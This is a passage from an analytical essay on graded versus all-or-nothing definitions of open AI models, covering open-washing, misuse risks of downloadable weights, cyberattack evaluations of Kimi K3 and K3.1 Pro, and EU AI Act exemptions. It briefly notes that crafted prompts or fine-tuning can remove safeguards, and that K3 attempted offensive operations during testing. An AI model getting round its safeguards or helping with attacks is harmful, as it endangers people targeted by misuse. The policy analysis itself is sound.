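Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view can accept every grade in the taxonomy and still insist that a model is either open or closed. The taxonomy answers that person only if the details it records would change a decision. The argument that they would goes roughly like this:

- Developers can release the components of a model separately.
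- Different benefits and risks depend on different components.
- A single verdict of "open" or "closed" therefore loses information that people need when they decide whether to release, use or regulate a model.

Eiras and colleagues never set the argument out in this form, and they take its conclusion for granted. They give good evidence that components can be released separately, since their survey includes many models whose developers published the weights but withheld the data. They give much less evidence for the claim about benefits and risks. They mention in passing that researchers can search a public dataset for toxic text, but they credit most benefits to "open source" as a whole.

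Liesenfeld and Dingemanse do argue for the conclusion, on the grounds that judging a model by one component gives a verdict that is accurate about that component but misleading about the rest. Almost half of all text generators look open if the only test is downloadable weights, but only a handful do if the test is openness about instruction tuning, the stage that turns a model into a chatbot.

The argument for grading by component works only for decisions that depend on several components. When a decision depends on one component, it is enough to know whether that component is open.

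### Whether freedom has degrees

The Open Source Initiative rejects degrees of openness on principle, arguing in *There are no "Degrees of Open"* that people either have the four freedoms or they don't. On this view, a model that comes with limits on its use, or without details of its training data, is not open source at all. OpenForum Europe agrees, and warns that gradients would make it less clear what counts as open source.

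Both organisations also worry about open-washing, which means calling a model open or open source while withholding most of what would justify the name. Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, raised this with Dingemanse in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* while the Initiative was drafting its definition. Maffulli argued that anyone who formalises degrees of openness helps the open-washers, and gave Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the early 2000s as an example. Maffulli added that companies still call software open source when they share it under agreements that restrict its use.

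The taxonomy is vulnerable to this criticism because it classes GPT-4's weights as "semi-open" on the grounds that people can pay to use the model. OpenAI could therefore accurately quote an academic paper that calls part of GPT-4 semi-open. A plainer name for that grade, such as "paid access only", would avoid the problem without changing the scheme.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think the greater danger lies in a single test. If the licence alone decides whether a model is open, a company can put an approved licence on its weights, the component that people can learn least from, and keep everything else secret. Lobbyists also have only one rule to weaken. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare this with fair trade coffee, which began as a grassroots movement to help farmers. Within a decade Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted the label, and its standards weakened.

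That history is a warning about standards in general and doesn't show that a graded scheme would hold up better. The criticism also applies much better to a test based only on licences than to the definition the Initiative published a few months later, which also requires code and data information. The Initiative's yes-or-no judgment already covers several components and sets a minimum for each.

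A strict label and a graded description can coexist, and the two sides of the forum thread nearly agreed on this. Maffulli suggested adding a column to Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's table to show whether each model passes the definition. Dingemanse replied that this would be fairly easy and that law and regulation probably do need a strict definition, but still wanted the grades because researchers and teachers can use a very open model even if its licence is restrictive.

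The label leaves out useful information about StarCoder2, a model that writes computer code. According to one participant in the thread, its developers had probably released enough about its training, including the dataset, to satisfy even the critics who wanted all data published. It would still fail the definition because its licence forbids certain uses, and Maffulli would class it with every other model that fails. But a researcher who wants to study training data would find it far more useful than a model that offers only permissively licensed weights.

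The taxonomy's grades alone wouldn't be enough to fill in the extra column. The Initiative accepts a description in place of data that the developer can't share, but the taxonomy would give that data D1, the lowest possible grade. A model with that grade for its pre-training data could therefore still earn the label.

Component grades and all-or-nothing labels can both be out of date. Eiras and colleagues graded Pythia's pre-training dataset, the Pile, D5 in 2024, although the site hosting it had already removed it after a copyright complaint. Copies still circulate. If an all-or-nothing label required the data itself, Pythia's status would depend on a dispute between the site and the complainant.

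### When one component decides

For misuse, the weights matter far more than anything else, because people who have them can remove the safeguards and keep the model for good, whatever the developer did with the other eleven components. Whether a developer could withdraw a dangerous model depends only on whether the public has downloaded the weights.

Eiras and colleagues admit that once a model is public, anyone can download it and use it indefinitely. The developer can change the licence later, but some honest users won't notice and malicious ones will ignore the change. If someone finds a serious problem after release, the developer of a closed model can cut off access through the API, but the developer of an open one can't. Eiras and colleagues also cite studies in which closed models showed fewer safety and security risks.

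They reply that closed models are less secure than people assume:

- Users can get past a closed model's safeguards with carefully written prompts, or by using the fine-tuning services that some companies sell.
- Closed weights can escape. An early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. Some customers also run closed models on their own machines, where the developer may be unable to withdraw them.
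- Regulation restrains companies that obey it, but criminals can build closed models of their own and sell them.
- The developer isn't the only safeguard. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon still has to obtain the materials and equipment, and the police and internet companies also protect people.

The Mistral leak is an odd example because it illustrates the objection. Mistral could not get the weights back once they had leaked. The reply about weak safeguards is better, but a company can repair a flaw in a model it hosts. Seger and her colleagues were worried about flaws in released models, which nobody can repair for every user.

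The reply about materials is convincing for chemical weapons but much less so for hacking. A hacker needs little more than a computer and a target, and an AI system can carry out much of the attack.

### The case for responsible release, and its time limit

Eiras and colleagues make fairly modest recommendations. They want developers to be free to open-source their models, and encouraged to do so where it makes economic sense. They oppose requiring it, because that would discourage investment. They think developers who release a model should publish its training and evaluation data, test it for risks before release, and arrange security audits for critical uses. Developers should also compare it with the nearest closed model and study its effects on society.

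The position paper limits this case to the "near to mid-term", which it defines by technology rather than dates. In the near term, people experiment with existing technology. In the mid-term, they adopt it widely and scale it up, and agents become common, but capabilities don't improve radically. The long term begins with an advance that makes AI dramatically more capable.

Eiras and colleagues treat catastrophes such as chemical warfare as long-term risks, and call them "not a substantial concern" for the models that existed in 2024. In the nearer term, they say, safety mainly means preventing models from producing toxic content, giving dangerous advice or following malicious instructions. They expect misuse to consist mostly of scams, harassment, sexual content and disinformation.

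Open-weight models can now do much more than that. The US standards agency NIST tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks in June 2026, scored 24 per cent. It also reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations during the evaluation.

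K3 was still well behind the best closed models. On 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never succeeded in running arbitrary code, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. The evaluators had switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would not get the same help. People who download K3 face no such safeguards unless they add them.

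Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. It warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In their extended report, Eiras and colleagues suggested that attackers would lose interest in old open models as better, closely monitored closed ones appeared. With a lag this short, attackers can move to the next open-weight model.

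These results show that the position paper's list of near-term harms is too mild, though none shows that a downloadable model could help someone start a chemical war. This makes the paper's time limit hard to apply. Today's models may still belong to the mid-term, because developers reached them largely by scaling up familiar methods. In that case, the paper's risk assessment is wrong for the period it covers. But the models may already be capable enough to count as long-term, and the paper makes no case for releasing long-term models.

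The extended report supports open release in the long term. It argues that openness would help researchers learn to control very capable systems and would keep power from concentrating in a few hands. But it calls the debate about such systems highly speculative, and a speculative argument is a weak basis for an irreversible release. Before releasing the most capable models, developers need evidence about each one, not just a general argument from 2024.

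### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the effect of training data

Access to a model's weights determines who can misuse it, but what they can do with it also depends on the training data. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgraded version of K3. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do.

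Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81 per cent. DeepSeek's rival model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent. The older K3 had scored only 33.3 per cent, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement. K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3, and Moonshot can't recall the weights once people download them.

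The cuts may also be reversible. Eiras and colleagues note that fine-tuning can efficiently make a model safer or remove its safeguards. Someone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power could try to teach the model what Moonshot left out.

The taxonomy's grades would not reflect any of this. A data grade depends on who can obtain the data, not what it contains, so the two versions of K3.1 Pro could get identical grades on every component. Releasing the data would let outsiders check what Moonshot removed, but the removal affects the weights either way. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to know its capabilities as well as its grades.

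### Where European law draws the line

Regulators can't base a company's duties on a long table of grades. They need a clear cutoff between open and closed models, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the models, but it exempts open-source models from both duties.

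Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticised this exemption when the Act was still a draft. They feared that companies would use an open licence to avoid the most demanding disclosures, and would have to publish only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Maffulli also thought the exemption made open-washing more tempting.

The Act as adopted ties the exemption to particular components. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it, but does not have to publish the training code or training data. Exempt developers must still publish the summary of training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

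In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on how it interprets these conditions. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or restricts use above a certain number of users. Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users would therefore disqualify it. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

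The result is a yes-or-no test based on a short list of components. It is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the training code. The taxonomy could help to apply the test, because requiring weights to be graded at least D4 would exclude Llama 2 and Cohere's Command R, whose licence forbids commercial use. But the taxonomy couldn't be used to check the information about architecture and use, because it doesn't grade documentation.

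Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest that regulators could instead set a cutoff on a model's total openness score. But a simple total would let a developer offset secret training data with high marks for published papers. A list of required components prevents that, and companies can see exactly what they have to release.

The Act also treats risk separately from openness. Its exemption does not cover models that pose what it calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A very capable model therefore has the full set of duties, however open its licence is. Lawmakers needed separate tests for openness and capability, and neither test is a simple choice between "open" and "closed".

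### Which benefits need data, and which need only weights

The position paper has its own problem with the word "open". After grading the components separately, Eiras and colleagues say that "open source" will mean all of a model's artifacts and components unless they state otherwise. They then list the benefits of open source, but in their own survey they found very few models close to this standard, and much of their evidence comes from models whose developers released little more than weights.

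Eiras et al. cite Latxa, a Basque model, and LeoLM, a German one, to show that open models can serve different communities. Both teams started from the weights of Llama 2, which has eight fully closed components out of ten. The projects are good evidence for the value of downloadable weights but almost no evidence for the value of open training data.

Eiras and colleagues don't sort the benefits by component, but the activities they describe make it possible to do so.

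| Benefit they claim | What the developer has to release |
|---|---|
| Cheaper use and less dependence on one supplier | weights, with a licence that allows commercial use |
| Adapting a model to a language or a specialised task | weights, though the original data helps |
| Studying a model's internal workings | weights |
| Saving energy by not repeating the training | weights |
| Repeating the developer's research | training code and data |
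| Finding toxic text in the training data | training data |
| Settling disputes about copyright | training data, or a good description of it |
| Checking the developer's safety tests | evaluation code and data, plus access to the model |

Most of the practical and economic benefits of openness require only a model's weights, and so does most misuse. The benefits of outside scrutiny usually require data or code. A company that publishes only weights therefore provides the practical benefits and creates the risk of misuse, but withholds much of what others need to check its work. It can't defend such a release by citing all the benefits of openness.

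The Open Source Initiative now sorts the benefits in a similar way, even though it rejects degrees of openness. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), it accepts that open weights have immediate value because they free adopters from a particular vendor. But it warns that without the data and code, people who build on a model inherit its developer's decisions and may be unable to fully audit or improve the model. This affects many people, because about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face.

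Sorting the benefits this way also gives developers an option that the all-or-nothing view leaves out. A company that considers its weights too dangerous to release could still publish its evaluation code and much of its data, so outsiders could check more of its claims. But data can be dangerous too. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point out that some datasets may contain images of child sexual abuse, and they want experts to examine such data in private before anyone publishes it.
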